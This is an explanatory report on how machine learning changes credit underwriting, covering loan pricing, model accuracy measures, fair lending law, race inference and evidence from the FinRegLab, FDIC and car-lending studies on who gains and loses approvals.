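# Machine learning in credit underwriting: what the evidence shows about who gained and who lost

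## How does a lender decide, and what does machine learning change?

In credit underwriting, a lender decides whether to lend to an applicant, how much, and on what terms. Fifty years ago an American borrower typically applied in person at a bank, where a loan officer made the decision and set the price (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025). Statistical scoring has since taken over much of that work. Since about 2010 many lenders have moved from simple scoring formulas to machine learning, which uses flexible models that find patterns in past loans by themselves, and have begun to use data that credit reports do not contain. American consumers owed more than $5 trillion in consumer credit in 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures quoted in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024).

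A lender builds such a model to predict whether a borrower will repay, but the prediction also determines who gets credit and who pays more for it. Other systems optimised for one narrow target can similarly change who gets a social good. Lending is unusually well measured because loan files record both the decision and, for people who got a loan, how the loan turned out.

### From application to price

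Underwriters traditionally consider the "five Cs", which Zhao and Cochran (2025) describe in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the US research nonprofit FinRegLab. Character is the applicant's record of repaying, capacity is income relative to existing debts, capital is savings, collateral is property the lender can seize, and conditions are the state of the economy. Most of the evidence on character comes from credit bureaus, companies that gather lenders' reports on their customers' accounts. A bureau file shows payment history, balances and the share of available credit in use. It can be up to 45 days out of date, and it often lacks rent and utility payments. An applicant with few or no past accounts has a thin file, which gives a lender little information.

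The model uses this material to estimate the probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay as agreed. Someone has to decide what counts as default. Zhao and Cochran counted a new account as a default if, within 12 months, the borrower fell 90 days or more behind, the lender wrote off the debt or seized the collateral, or the borrower went bankrupt. Most modellers choose a window of 12 to 24 months, long enough for 70% to 90% of eventual defaults to appear. A longer window captures more defaults, but it requires training on older loans and includes more defaults caused by job losses and illnesses that nothing in the application could have predicted.

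The lender then compares the estimate with its risk cutoff, the highest default probability it will accept. Applicants at or below the cutoff get an offer, and its price usually depends on the same estimate.

The simplest case is a one-year loan on which the lender recovers nothing after a default. Let c be the lender's cost of funds, p the default probability and r the interest rate. For each dollar lent, the lender collects 1 + r with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so it expects (1 − p)(1 + r). It owes 1 + c to whoever supplied the money. It breaks even when the two amounts match:

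1 + r = (1 + c) / (1 − p)

With c = 5%, the break-even rate is 8.2% for a borrower with a 3% chance of default and 11.7% for one with a 6% chance. Doubling the estimated risk roughly doubles the margin over the cost of funds, from 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points, and the borrowers who repay cover the losses on those who do not. The formula also links price to the cutoff. A lender that cannot or will not charge more than 36% would lose money on anyone whose default probability exceeds about 23%, so it refuses them.

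In practice, borrowers repay in instalments and may default early or late, so the platform that Coots and colleagues studied uses a cumulative loss rate, the share of the principal that it expects never to collect. Suppose a $9,000 loan has a 4% chance of default while $6,000 is outstanding and a further 2% chance while $3,000 is outstanding, and the lender recovers nothing after a default. The expected loss is $300, or 3.3% of the principal, although the total chance of default is 6%. The platform also aims for a higher return on riskier loans, so its riskier customers pay somewhat more than break-even pricing would require.

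### Three changes that often arrive together

Lenders have made three separate changes to this process, and discussions of "AI in lending" tend to run them together.

Even a fixed formula fully automates underwriting if it approves and prices every application without human review. At the car lender in Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), *Rise of the Machines*, human underwriters had guidelines on how to weigh a borrower's credit score, income and other risk factors when they priced a loan. Automation removes the discretion that officers have beyond such guidelines. That discretion might reflect real expertise, fatigue or a personal stake in closing the deal. Jansen and colleagues point out that nobody knew how much of the apparent effect of online lenders and machine learning came simply from removing human underwriters. Sarah Khoei investigates why some lenders process most applications automatically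 while others still rely mainly on human underwriters.

Lenders can supplement the credit report with alternative data, which is information from outside the standard report, such as an applicant's education, employment, or device. Cash-flow data, the record of money going into and out of a bank account, is the type most directly connected to repayment. A lender can use any of this data in a traditional scoring formula.

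A lender can also replace a scorecard with a flexible model while keeping the same data and degree of automation. A scorecard is usually a logistic regression on a modest number of variables. It gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Because the scorecard only adds weighted inputs, a given fact about an applicant moves the score in the same direction for everyone.

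An invented pool of 4,000 applicants shows where that goes wrong. The lender knows whether each person's credit file is long or thin and whether they have recently opened a new account. A new account may be a sign of mounting debt for someone with a long file, but for someone with a thin file it may mean that another lender has just checked and approved them.

| Applicants (1,000 in each row) | Actual default rate | Scorecard's estimate | Decision tree's estimate |
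|---|---|---|---|
| Long file, no new account | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Long file, new account | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| Thin file, no new account | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| Thin file, new account | 8% | 10% | 8% |

Across the whole pool, people with and without a new account both default at 7%, so the scorecard gives the new account no weight and separates applicants by file length alone. A decision tree sorts people by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. It splits first on file length, because that separates a group with a 4% default rate from one with a 10% rate, and then looks for the best split within each branch. There, a new account goes with a much higher default rate in one branch and a much lower one in the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that what one variable predicts depends on another.

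XGBoost, the method that Zhao and Cochran used, combines many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of those before it. With hundreds of variables, it can find interactions that nobody thought to look for. But it is harder to see how any one variable affects the result, so lenders often limit the model's complexity or use separate tools to explain its output. Its advantage over a scorecard also depends on how good the scorecard was. Developers commonly build a separate scorecard for each major segment of applicants, including those with thin files, and in the example above that would have been enough to match the tree.

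Many online lenders made all three changes at once. The platform in the audit by Coots and colleagues takes applications online, uses both traditional and non-traditional information, and approves and prices loans with no human involvement. Comparing such a firm with a bank branch cannot show which change caused any difference between them. Zhao and Cochran's design can separate the effects of two of the changes, because they fitted both logistic regressions and XGBoost models, using bureau data, bank-account data or both.

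### What it means for a model to be better

Researchers most often summarise a model's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the invented pool, the scorecard's AUC is 0.62 and the tree's is 0.65.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. If a lender doubled every default probability its model produced, the AUC would not change, but a borrower with a true risk of 3% would face an interest rate of 11.7% instead of 8.2%. Pricing therefore also requires calibration, which means that people in every group default at the rate the model predicts for them. Both models in the example are calibrated for the pool as a whole. Of the 2,000 people the scorecard rates at 4%, for instance, exactly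 4% default.

Estimates that are accurate overall can still be wrong for particular groups. Suppose that most of the long-file applicants without a new account were women, and most of those with one were men. The scorecard would rate both at 4%, overstating the women's risk and understating the men's, even though it was given no information about sex. A model that does not receive race, sex or other protected characteristics is called a blind model, but the term describes only its inputs. Such a model can miss real differences in risk between groups, as here. A flexible blind model can also, in effect, reconstruct the excluded characteristic from a combination of permitted ones, which Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) call triangulation in *Predictably Unequal*.

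A change of model can affect whether applicants get a loan and what they pay for it. With a risk cutoff of 9%, the scorecard rejects every thin-file applicant, while the tree approves the thousand of them who have a new account. At the same 5% cost of funds, switching to the tree lowers the break-even rate for long-file applicants without a new account from 9.4% to 7.1% and raises it to 11.7% for those with one. The applicants' underlying risk is unchanged, so these gains and losses come entirely from the lender telling people apart more finely.

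### What the law forbids, and how auditors guess race

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars creditors from discriminating against applicants in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, or the good-faith exercise of rights under consumer credit law (Department of Justice, *The Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). Coots and colleagues explain that courts have found two types of violation in the fair lending statutes. Disparate treatment is a decision deliberately based on a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without adequate justification. In lending, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) recently dropped disparate impact from its rules under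 the Act, and two organisations have sued over the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). To avoid disparate treatment, lenders keep protected characteristics out of their models.

Outside home mortgages, the Act's regulations generally bar lenders from asking applicants their race, so the loan file does not contain it. Auditors checking compliance infer it instead, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB described its version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

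The method starts from the surname. In the 2000 census, 73% of people called Smith reported being non-Hispanic White, so any Smith begins with a 73% probability of being White. For each racial group, the auditor then multiplies the surname probability by the share of the group's adults nationwide who live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose there are only two groups, and the neighbourhood holds five times as large a share of the nation's non-White adults as of its White adults. This gives relative weights of 0.73 × 1 for White and 0.27 × 5 for everyone else, so Smith's probability of being White drops to 0.73 / (0.73 + 1.35), or 35%. The real calculation uses six categories. An auditor can count each loan in proportion to these probabilities, so this one counts as 0.35 of a loan to a White borrower.

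The CFPB tested the result on 190,435 mortgage applications, where lenders do record race. When a random Black applicant was compared with a random applicant who was not Black, the Black applicant had the higher estimated probability of being Black 95% of the time. The probabilities therefore rank applicants well, but they don't establish any one person's race. Converting them into firm labels adds error. When only people above 80% were counted as Hispanic, the estimate was 25% below the number who had reported being Hispanic. The errors also vary by group. Many surnames are missing from the census list, especially those of minorities, and the census sometimes records no members of a group in places where some live, as Imai, Olivella and Rosenman note in *Addressing census data problems in race imputation*. Estimates of racial gaps outside mortgages are subject to the same errors, and inaccurate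 labels tend to make a gap look smaller than it is.

### The applicants whose repayment nobody sees

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, which is a persistent problem in both building and testing models.

In the invented pool, a lender that had always used the scorecard with a 9% cutoff would have no repayment records for thin-file applicants. A decision tree trained on its past loans could not show that half of those applicants were worth approving. Credit bureau records help, because other lenders may have approved some of these applicants, but the records do not show how people rejected by every lender would have repaid. Zhao and Cochran's data, for example, covered 750,266 consumers, all of whom had opened a new credit account and linked a bank account to a data service.

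Accepted applicants are the ones an earlier model judged least risky, and Kozodoi and colleagues show that testing a scorecard on them overstates how well it will do on everyone who applies. A statistician can partly correct for this selection if the lender always followed a formula based on recorded variables. But if staff sometimes overrode the formula for reasons they did not record, such as a court judgment against the applicant, accepted and rejected people with identical files may differ in ways that a statistician cannot detect from the data.

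Lenders have long tried to guess how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The crudest version scores the rejects with the existing model and treats those above some threshold of predicted risk as defaulters, which risks feeding the model's own errors back into it. Approving some applicants at random and recording whether they repay avoids this problem, but few lenders will knowingly make loans they expect to lose money on. Kozodoi and colleagues, who had such a sample from a micro-lender, found only one earlier group of researchers with comparable data. They concluded that reject inference improves scorecards only modestly. Correcting how scorecards are evaluated was more useful. When they combined the known outcomes with prior estimates of how rejects would repay, and used the result to choose how many applicants to accept, profit rose by about 8%.

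### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about the distributional effects of machine learning rests on four types of study, with different weaknesses.

The most common method is simulation on past loans. Fuster and colleagues used data on US mortgages to predict default with both traditional and machine learning models. Because the borrowers and the data stay the same, any difference in the predictions comes from the model, which isolates the effect of flexibility better than any comparison between firms. But no one in a simulation receives a different loan. A borrower whose quoted rate rises from 9.4% to 11.7% might go to a competitor or default because of the larger payment, and the past data contain neither response. Simulations also lack repayment data for applicants who were rejected.

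Randomised experiments measure cause and effect directly. Jansen and colleagues used one in car lending to compare human underwriting with full automation, so later differences in default and profit could not come from one side having received easier applications. A lender can also randomly approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse, which shows how they repay. If researchers also follow the applicants who remained without a loan, they can learn whether borrowing left the others better off. But an experiment covers one lender's applicants for one product over one period, so it provides little evidence about what happens once every competitor adopts the same system.

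Lenders and regulators have also compared new models with conventional baseline models by scoring the same applicants with both. They measure how many more applicants the new model approves and at what APR, the yearly cost of a loan including most fees. These comparisons use real loan offers and can include repayment by borrowers whom the baseline would have rejected. However, the lender usually builds the baseline, and a weak one makes the new model look better by comparison. Applicants whom the baseline would have rejected might also have been able to borrow elsewhere.

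An audit of realised profits tests whether a lender priced people correctly, given how they repaid. Default rates alone cannot show this. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If one group's approved members cluster around 2% and another's around 8%, the second group will default about four times as often, even though the lender's rule is fair. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because a group's average risk is a poor guide to the cutoff the lender applied. Profits are more informative because a lender that prices risk accurately should earn about the same on each group. In the invented pool, the lender using the scorecard charges all long-file borrowers 9.4%, and earns 7.2% on those without a new account and 2.8% on those with one. An auditor could detect the mispricing from that gap without seeing the model.

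Coots and colleagues applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. For each group they computed the internal rate of return, the annual rate at which the repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out. They also had to check whether the platform's preference for higher returns on riskier loans could alone explain any gaps. Such an audit needs years of repayment data and access that lenders rarely grant. It covers only people who received loans, so it cannot detect a lender that prices its customers fairly but wrongly refuses others. Equal profit is also only a standard of accurate pricing, so a lender could meet it even if every borrower would have been better off without the loan.

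## How much better does machine learning predict default?

Researchers have reported for more than fifteen years that machine learning predicts default better than the models lenders already had. The first well-known result came from *Consumer Credit Risk Models via Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Khandani, Kim and Lo, 2010), which forecast missed credit card payments for a sample of one large commercial bank's customers. It combined credit bureau files with the customers' transactions from January 2005 to April 2009. Forecast and actual delinquencies moved closely together, with an R-squared of 85%. Khandani and colleagues estimated that cutting credit lines based on the forecasts would reduce total losses by 6% to 25%.

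It is hard to tell from those figures how much machine learning itself contributed. The forecasts used transaction records, which an ordinary scorecard lacks, and covered existing cardholders, about whom a bank knows far more than it knows about new applicants. This kind of R-squared also measures only how closely forecasts rise and fall with the true rate, so forecasts that were always half the true rate would score as well as exact ones.

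According to Zhao and Cochran, academic surveys have counted more than 100 papers from the past decade on machine learning in credit underwriting. The papers generally report better predictions, but most change either the model or the data, not both. Zhao and Cochran's study, which FinRegLab published in July 2025, changes each separately and both together for the same people.

### The FinRegLab comparison

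Zhao and Cochran started with 750,266 records of people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. They dropped 2,588 with no credit score, 90,342 with bank records too patchy to use, and 232,790 without six months of history in a main checking account. That left 424,546 records. Some people appear more than once because they opened accounts in different months. About 2.25% defaulted within a year.

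Zhao and Cochran built the logistic regressions much as a bank would. For bureau data, they divided people into five segments by credit history and fitted a separate scorecard to each. The XGBoost models could use every eligible variable, including 1,976 from bank records, such as the number of days with a negative balance, the ratio of spending to income and the time since the last overdraft. Zhao and Cochran then tested every model on accounts opened in three held-out months, which included 2,468 defaults.

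| Data | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, machine learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-account data only | 0.7822 | 0.7987 | 0.0165 |
| Credit bureau data only | 0.8653 | 0.8831 | 0.0178 |
| Bureau and bank-account data | 0.8682 | 0.8854 | 0.0172 |
| Commercial credit score and bank-account data | 0.8704 | 0.8723 | 0.0019 |

Switching from logistic regression to machine learning helped about six times as much as adding bank-account data to the bureau file, which raised the logistic regression's AUC by only 0.0029. Bank-account data alone ranked people fairly well, but no lender with access to a bureau file would want to rely on it for ordinary borrowers, because the best model using only bank-account data would approve about twice as many eventual defaulters as the machine learning models that used both.

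The models in the bottom row of the table had all the bank-account variables but only a single number from the bureau file, the commercial score. Without the detailed bureau variables, the more flexible model predicted almost no better. Most of XGBoost's gain must therefore come from combinations of bureau variables that a scorecard scores separately and adds up. Fuster and colleagues, whose mortgage models used far fewer variables, also found a smaller gain, from 0.8537 to 0.8602.

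The gain also depends on the quality of the baseline. The commercial score alone had an AUC of 0.8662, slightly above the 0.8653 of Zhao and Cochran's own logistic regression. The score's developers used loans from an earlier period, while the regression was trained on accounts opened in the same year as the test accounts. A custom scorecard that only matches an off-the-shelf score despite that advantage is respectable, but probably not the best a large lender could build. A lender with a stronger scorecard should expect a gain below 0.0178.

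### How a gain of 0.018 moves thousands of decisions

The AUC was 0.8653 for logistic regression and 0.8831 for the machine learning model. If you randomly pick one future defaulter and one person who will repay, logistic regression ranks them in the wrong order 13.5% of the time and the machine learning model 11.7% of the time, a reduction in errors of about one-eighth.

To estimate what this meant for approvals, Zhao and Cochran simulated lenders with cutoffs of 3%, 5% and 7%, which they associate with prime, near-prime and subprime lending. They reweighted the results to match the credit scores of everyone in the country who opened a new account in the period.

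| Model | Approved at 3% | Defaulters approved at 3% | Approved at 5% | Defaulters approved at 5% | Approved at 7% | Defaulters approved at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, bureau data | 65.18% | 12.40% | 74.88% | 22.03% | 81.01% | 31.84% |
| Logistic regression, both | 65.71% | 13.10% | 75.20% | 22.21% | 81.32% | 31.59% |
| Machine learning, bureau data | 67.66% | 11.23% | 76.00% | 18.88% | 81.18% | 27.15% |
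| Machine learning, both | 68.21% | 11.79% | 76.49% | 19.22% | 81.65% | 27.44% |

The columns on defaulters show the share of all eventual defaulters whom the model approves. At the 3% cutoff, machine learning raises the approval rate by 2.5 percentage points, bank-account data raises it by 0.5, and the two together raise it by 3.0.

Converting these shares into numbers of people requires the reweighted pool's default rate, which the table implies is about 4%. The logistic regression on bureau data places 9.7% of applicants and 9.6% of defaulters between the 3% and 5% cutoffs. Because the two shares are nearly equal, this group defaults at about the pool's average rate, which must lie between 3% and 5% if the model is calibrated.

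In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 applicants, 4,000 of whom will default, the logistic regression with a 3% cutoff approves 65,180 people, including 496 defaulters. With the same cutoff, the machine learning model approves 67,660, including 449 defaulters. It makes 2,480 more loans with 47 fewer defaults, which lowers the default rate among borrowers from 0.76% to 0.66%.

AUC doesn't reflect how many decisions change, because it averages over all 384 million pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, and most of those pairs don't affect any decision. A lender with a 3% cutoff rejects an applicant whether the model puts the risk of default at 20% or 30%. But the logistic regression gives about 9,700 of the 100,000 applicants a risk between 3% and 5%, and more are just below 3%. For them, a revision of one percentage point can change the decision.

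The net change in approvals can also understate how many applicants get a different decision. At the 7% cutoff, machine learning raises approvals by only 170 per 100,000, but it approves 358 more repayers and 188 fewer defaulters. Those two figures are themselves net, so the number of applicants whose decision changes is larger than their sum.

A more accurate model tends to raise approvals at strict lenders, but the gain shrinks as the cutoff gets looser and can become a loss. Suppose a scorecard gives ten applicants a risk of 4% each, and a better model separates them into five with a 2% risk and five with a 6% risk. With the better model, a lender with a 3% cutoff would approve five applicants instead of none, while a lender with a 5% cutoff would approve five instead of all ten. Approvals fell in one of Zhao and Cochran's simulations. At the 7% cutoff, replacing the commercial score with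 a machine learning model built on that score and bank-account data cut approvals from 81.49% to 79.37% and the share of defaulters approved from 31.56% to 27.14%.

Zhao and Cochran also scale up the gain at the 3% cutoff, which is nearly 4% of the baseline's approvals. Applied to the accounts that Americans opened in 2023 at similar levels of risk, it would mean about two million more credit cards and 152,000 more mortgages. These figures are best read as upper limits because everyone in the sample had opened an account, which means some lender had already accepted the people the new model adds. The simulation shows that a given lender could safely accept more of them.

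A higher AUC does not necessarily mean a higher profit. Zhao and Cochran assume in their simulations that every repaid loan earns the same amount and every default costs the same amount. But as they point out, a card issuer may make its money from customers who carry a balance. It might do better with a model that separates risks well among near-prime applicants, where those customers are common, even if another model ranks the whole population better.

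### Results by credit history, income and race

Gains were widespread, but very uneven in size. The next table shows approval rates at the 3% cutoff.

| Group | AUC on bureau data, logistic regression to machine learning | Logistic regression, bureau data | Logistic regression, both | Machine learning, bureau data | Machine learning, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent serious credit problem | 0.7293 to 0.7577 | 8.54% | 9.56% | 13.10% | 15.00% |
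| Older serious credit problem | 0.7655 to 0.8057 | 48.15% | 48.76% | 54.59% | 55.53% |
| No serious credit problem | 0.8331 to 0.8565 | 90.80% | 91.13% | 90.69% | 90.64% |
| Income up to $51,000 | 0.8180 to 0.8425 | 40.28% | 38.51% | 42.95% | 42.02% |
| Income above $51,000 | 0.8665 to 0.8838 | 69.85% | 70.80% | 72.29% | 73.11% |
| Black or Hispanic | 0.8459 to 0.8709 | 56.68% | 56.73% | 60.21% | 60.74% |
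| White | 0.8704 to 0.8851 | 68.97% | 69.63% | 71.48% | 71.90% |

Every model ranks people less accurately within each credit-history group than across the whole population. Much of an overall AUC of 0.87 comes from the easy task of separating people with recent delinquencies, about 10% of whom defaulted, from people with clean records, 0.8% of whom defaulted. It is harder to identify who will repay among people with past credit problems, and this is where the flexible model changed approvals most. It raised the approval rate for people with a recent serious problem from 8.5% to 13.1%, while the share of that group's defaulters who were approved rose only from 1.4% to 1.6%.

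Approvals barely changed for people with clean records. The benefit went to the lender, because the model approved 41% of that group's defaulters, down from 48%.

Adding bank-account data lowered the approval rate for people on lower incomes at the 3% cutoff, by 1.8 points with logistic regression and by 0.9 points with machine learning, while people on higher incomes gained in both cases. This may be partly because Zhao and Cochran defined income as the money flowing into a person's linked accounts over a year, and the models that use bank-account data have much the same information. Someone who had linked only one of several accounts could therefore be counted as lower-income in the study and also appear poor in the model's data. These models also approved fewer of the lower-income applicants who defaulted, so some of the refusals spared people a debt they would not have repaid. Still,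 for lower-income applicants to a strict lender, the best of the four models was machine learning on the bureau file alone.

Zhao and Cochran used the credit bureau's estimates of race, which are based on names and location and are subject to the errors common to such methods. At the 3% cutoff, machine learning on bureau data raised approvals by 3.5 points for Black and Hispanic applicants and by 2.5 points for white applicants, narrowing the gap from 12.3 to 11.3 points. At the 7% cutoff, approvals fell by 0.1 points for Black and Hispanic applicants and rose by 0.3 points for white applicants, widening the gap from 7.4 to 7.8 points. These figures do not cover loan prices.

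### Limits of the comparison

The sample over-represents people with good credit and higher incomes, because Zhao and Cochran needed consumers who had both a loan and a bank account linked to a data service. Reweighting corrects the mix of scores, but not differences between people with the same score who do and do not link their accounts. The data included only about 2,000 people whom the most widely used credit scores could not rate, and about 3,000 who had a score but no more than two credit accounts. Zhao and Cochran considered these numbers too small for reliable results. They believe bank-account data would have done better with more such people in the sample, but say they cannot prove it. The 0.0029 gain is an estimate for people whose bureau files are already informative.

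The machine learning models also had more freedom than many lenders would allow. Zhao and Cochran found that removing even the least predictive variables usually made predictions on unseen data worse, so they kept every eligible variable. Banks often start with many variables and cut the list sharply, partly because US law requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons. Some also require predicted risk to move in only one direction as each variable increases, which Zhao and Cochran did not. A model under such constraints will keep only part of the gain. In *Benchmarking alternative interpretable machine learning models for corporate probability of default*, Jacobs (2024), a model validator at the US bank PNC, encountered this trade-off with loans to companies and questioned whether the modest improvement from models built to be explainable was worth having.

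JPMorgan Chase and Capital One supported the study, as Zhao and Cochran disclose. Both lenders have an interest in whether regulators view these methods favorably. The study's design leaves less room for bias than most, since every model was tested on the same people in the same way, and the published results include cases where the new models reduced access to credit. The researchers' choices could matter most in how strong they made the logistic regression, and the commercial score provides an independent check on that.

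### Why a test on past loans flatters a model

Zhao and Cochran held back July 2018, November 2018 and March 2019 for testing and trained their models on the months in between. A lender scoring an application in March 2019 could not have used such recent loans, because a model that predicts default within 12 months has to learn from loans that have already run for 12 months. The lender's newest usable examples would date from March 2018. Zhao and Cochran wanted to test on a separate later period, but the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted repayment too much. They acknowledge that their method tends to produce higher scores than a real test on future loans.

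Before comparing approvals, they also removed a second source of error by adjusting each model's estimates to fit the defaults that actually occurred in the test months. This is a fair way to compare models because it puts them all on the same scale. But a lender has to apply its cutoff before it knows how many borrowers will default. If its model overestimates or underestimates default overall, the lender will approve too few or too many applicants, even if the model ranks them well.

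That error can be very large. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a working paper from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, measured it using millions of American mortgages from 2004 to 2016. They trained a logistic regression on the loans from a single year, using what a lender knows at the start, such as the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house, and the borrower's debts relative to income. Then they used it to predict how many loans from every other year would default within 24 months, and repeated the exercise for each of the 13 years. Their measure is the gap between predicted and actual defaults as a percentage of actual defaults:

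error = 100 × (predicted defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults

Among home purchase loans, 11.8% of those from 2007 defaulted, compared with 1.4% of those from 2015. A model trained on the 2007 loans predicted 363% too many defaults for 2015. It would have put the average home buyer's risk at about 6.6% instead of 1.4%, so a lender that rejected applicants with a predicted risk above 3% would have turned away many people who went on to repay. A model trained on the 2015 loans missed more than 84% of the 2007 defaults.

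The model trained on 2006 loans underpredicted defaults just one year later, in 2007, by 37% for home purchases and by more than 52% for refinancing. Models stayed much more accurate in calmer times. One trained on 2012 purchase loans was never more than 20% off for the years from 2013 to 2016.

Kiefer and Mayock found that even perfect economic forecasts would have reduced these errors without eliminating them. They gave the model the actual path of local house prices, local unemployment and mortgage rates over the two years after each loan. The 2006 model still underpredicted 2007 defaults by 12% for purchases and 32% for refinancing, and one trained on 2005 purchase loans overpredicted defaults for 2015 by 109%.

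The remaining error comes from changes in how the variables relate to default. In the 2007 loans, borrowers who had put almost nothing down were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than borrowers with a down payment of over 40%. In the 2016 loans, the difference was under one point. House prices explain much of this change. Local prices fell by an average of 12% in the two years after the 2007 purchases, so buyers without a down payment soon owed more than the house was worth and could not sell to clear the debt. After the 2016 purchases, prices rose by 12%. A model trained on only one of these periods learns a weight for the down payment that is wrong for the other. This is a form of the Lucas critique, the argument that a statistical relationship estimated under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

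### Does flexibility help when conditions change?

Kiefer and Mayock gave a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, the same inputs as the logistic regression with perfect foresight. The forest is more flexible, but its predictions for other years were usually worse, and they deteriorated faster as the years grew further apart. This suggests that the regression's rigidity was not the only problem. Training on loans from a mix of good and bad times generally made the regression's predictions more stable but did little for the forest's.

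This is weaker evidence against machine learning than it may appear. Kiefer and Mayock had only a handful of variables, most of which push risk steadily in one direction, so the forest had few patterns to find that a logistic regression would miss. Their way of counting defaults also put the forest at a disadvantage. For the logistic regression they added up the predicted probabilities, but for the forest they counted a loan as a default if at least 70% of the trees voted that way, a threshold they had tuned on loans from 2004. A count based on a fixed vote threshold can be badly wrong when the true default rate changes. They also trained the trees on samples in which half the loans were defaults, because defaults are rare and a forest trained on the raw data tends to overlook them. In their checks, the raw data gave even worse results. Kiefer and Mayock measured only the number of defaults,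 so their results don't show whether the forest still ranked borrowers well.

Evidence from China points the other way. In *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019) used a large Chinese fintech company's transaction data from May to September 2017. They compared models in normal times and after a change in the rules on shadow banking (lending outside the regular banking system) reduced lending and worsened credit conditions. After the change, the model that combined machine learning with non-traditional data predicted losses and defaults better than traditional models did. Its advantage was smaller for borrowers with longer credit histories.

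Gambacorta and colleagues changed the data along with the method, so the resilience may come from fresh information about borrowers' behavior rather than from the method's flexibility. *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also changed both, comparing big data and machine learning with a bank's traditional approach on 1.8 million loans from a Chinese online bank to small firms. The finding on long credit histories fits the explanation that fresh information matters. American mortgage borrowers mostly have long files, and the forest in the FDIC paper had no new information about them. A lender that switches to machine learning on the same bureau data should probably expect better ranking of borrowers but no protection from a recession.

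Lenders respond to model ageing by retraining on recent loans and watching results after launch, both of which take time. Zhao and Cochran explain that modellers prefer recent loans because they resemble current applicants, but Kiefer and Mayock's results suggest that a logistic regression also needs loans from downturns, which are old after a long expansion.

### Learning only from approved loans

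The missing records of rejected applicants can mislead a flexible model more than a scorecard. Suppose a lender has always refused anyone with more than three late payments. A logistic regression that adds a fixed amount of risk for each late payment will extend that trend to an applicant with eight. A decision tree will instead assign the applicant the default rate of the nearest group in its data, people with three late payments, which may be far too low. The tree could still look better than the regression on a test that contains only approved loans, and the weakness would appear only if the lender used the tree to lend to people its old rule had excluded.

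Zhao and Cochran's data are less exposed to this problem than one lender's files, because they include accounts from many lenders with different cutoffs and cover every band of credit scores. They did not try to fill in outcomes for applicants whom every lender had refused. Modellers who do sometimes enter each rejected applicant twice, once as a defaulter and once as a repayer, and weight the two copies by an existing model's estimate of the risk.

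## What happened when algorithms replaced loan officers?

A model that ranks past borrowers well may still do no better than the staff it replaces when it makes the lending decisions. Jansen and colleagues could compare the two directly because a large American car lender randomly assigned about two million loan applications to either its own underwriters or an automated system.

### A randomised experiment in car loans

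Dealers arrange about 90% of American car loans by forwarding the buyer's application to several lenders (Khoei 2025, *When Models Fail*). In the experiment, the underwriters bid against competitors for each loan. A higher interest rate earns more if the bid wins, but makes the dealer more likely to choose another lender.

The lender bought loans from about 4,000 dealerships in 40 states. Its customers paid an average of nearly 19% a year, and about 23% defaulted. The staff's guidelines sorted applicants into risk tiers, each with its own rate. The automated system combined the risk factors in one equation, which Jansen and colleagues describe as the product of a regression. The system was closer to a traditional scorecard than to machine learning, so the experiment measures the effect of replacing judgment and tiers with a formula.

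The two million applications led to about 140,000 loans. Jansen and colleagues defined profit as the present value of what the lender collected, including money recovered after a default, minus what it had paid for the loan, as a share of that payment. Loans underwritten by staff earned 26.4%, and those underwritten by the machine earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative gain of 10.2%. The machine's borrowers defaulted 1.6 points less often, a relative reduction of 6.8%. About 58,000 loans were still running when the data ended, so their profit is an estimate. Among the 18,887 loans whose full term had run out, the machine's lead was almost the same, at 2.5 points.

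Jansen and colleagues had data only on loans, not on the applicants whom the lender rejected or lost to a competitor, as Sasha Indarte of the Wharton School pointed out when discussing their work at a 2021 conference. They therefore could not check that the two pools of applications were alike, or tell how much of the lower default rate came from choosing different borrowers and how much from offering the same borrowers different terms. The machine made about 49% of the loans, so its lower default rate did not come from lending to far fewer people.

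### Where the machine did better

The machine's profit advantage over the staff was largest among the riskiest borrowers. Jansen and colleagues divided borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio. The table shows the machine's profit minus the staff's, in percentage points.

| Credit score | High debt relative to income | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.31 | 3.98 | 2.39 |
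| Medium | 3.52 | 2.92 | 1.77 |
| High | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.64 |

According to the published abstract, humans and the machine performed similarly on low-risk, simple loans. The table supports a weaker claim, because the gap for the safest borrowers was still 2.64 points, about half the gap for the riskiest.

Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that people struggle with complicated cases. Using more than 15 years of earlier loans, they measured how hard each kind of loan was for a statistical model to predict. The machine's advantage over people was larger for the kinds that were harder to predict.

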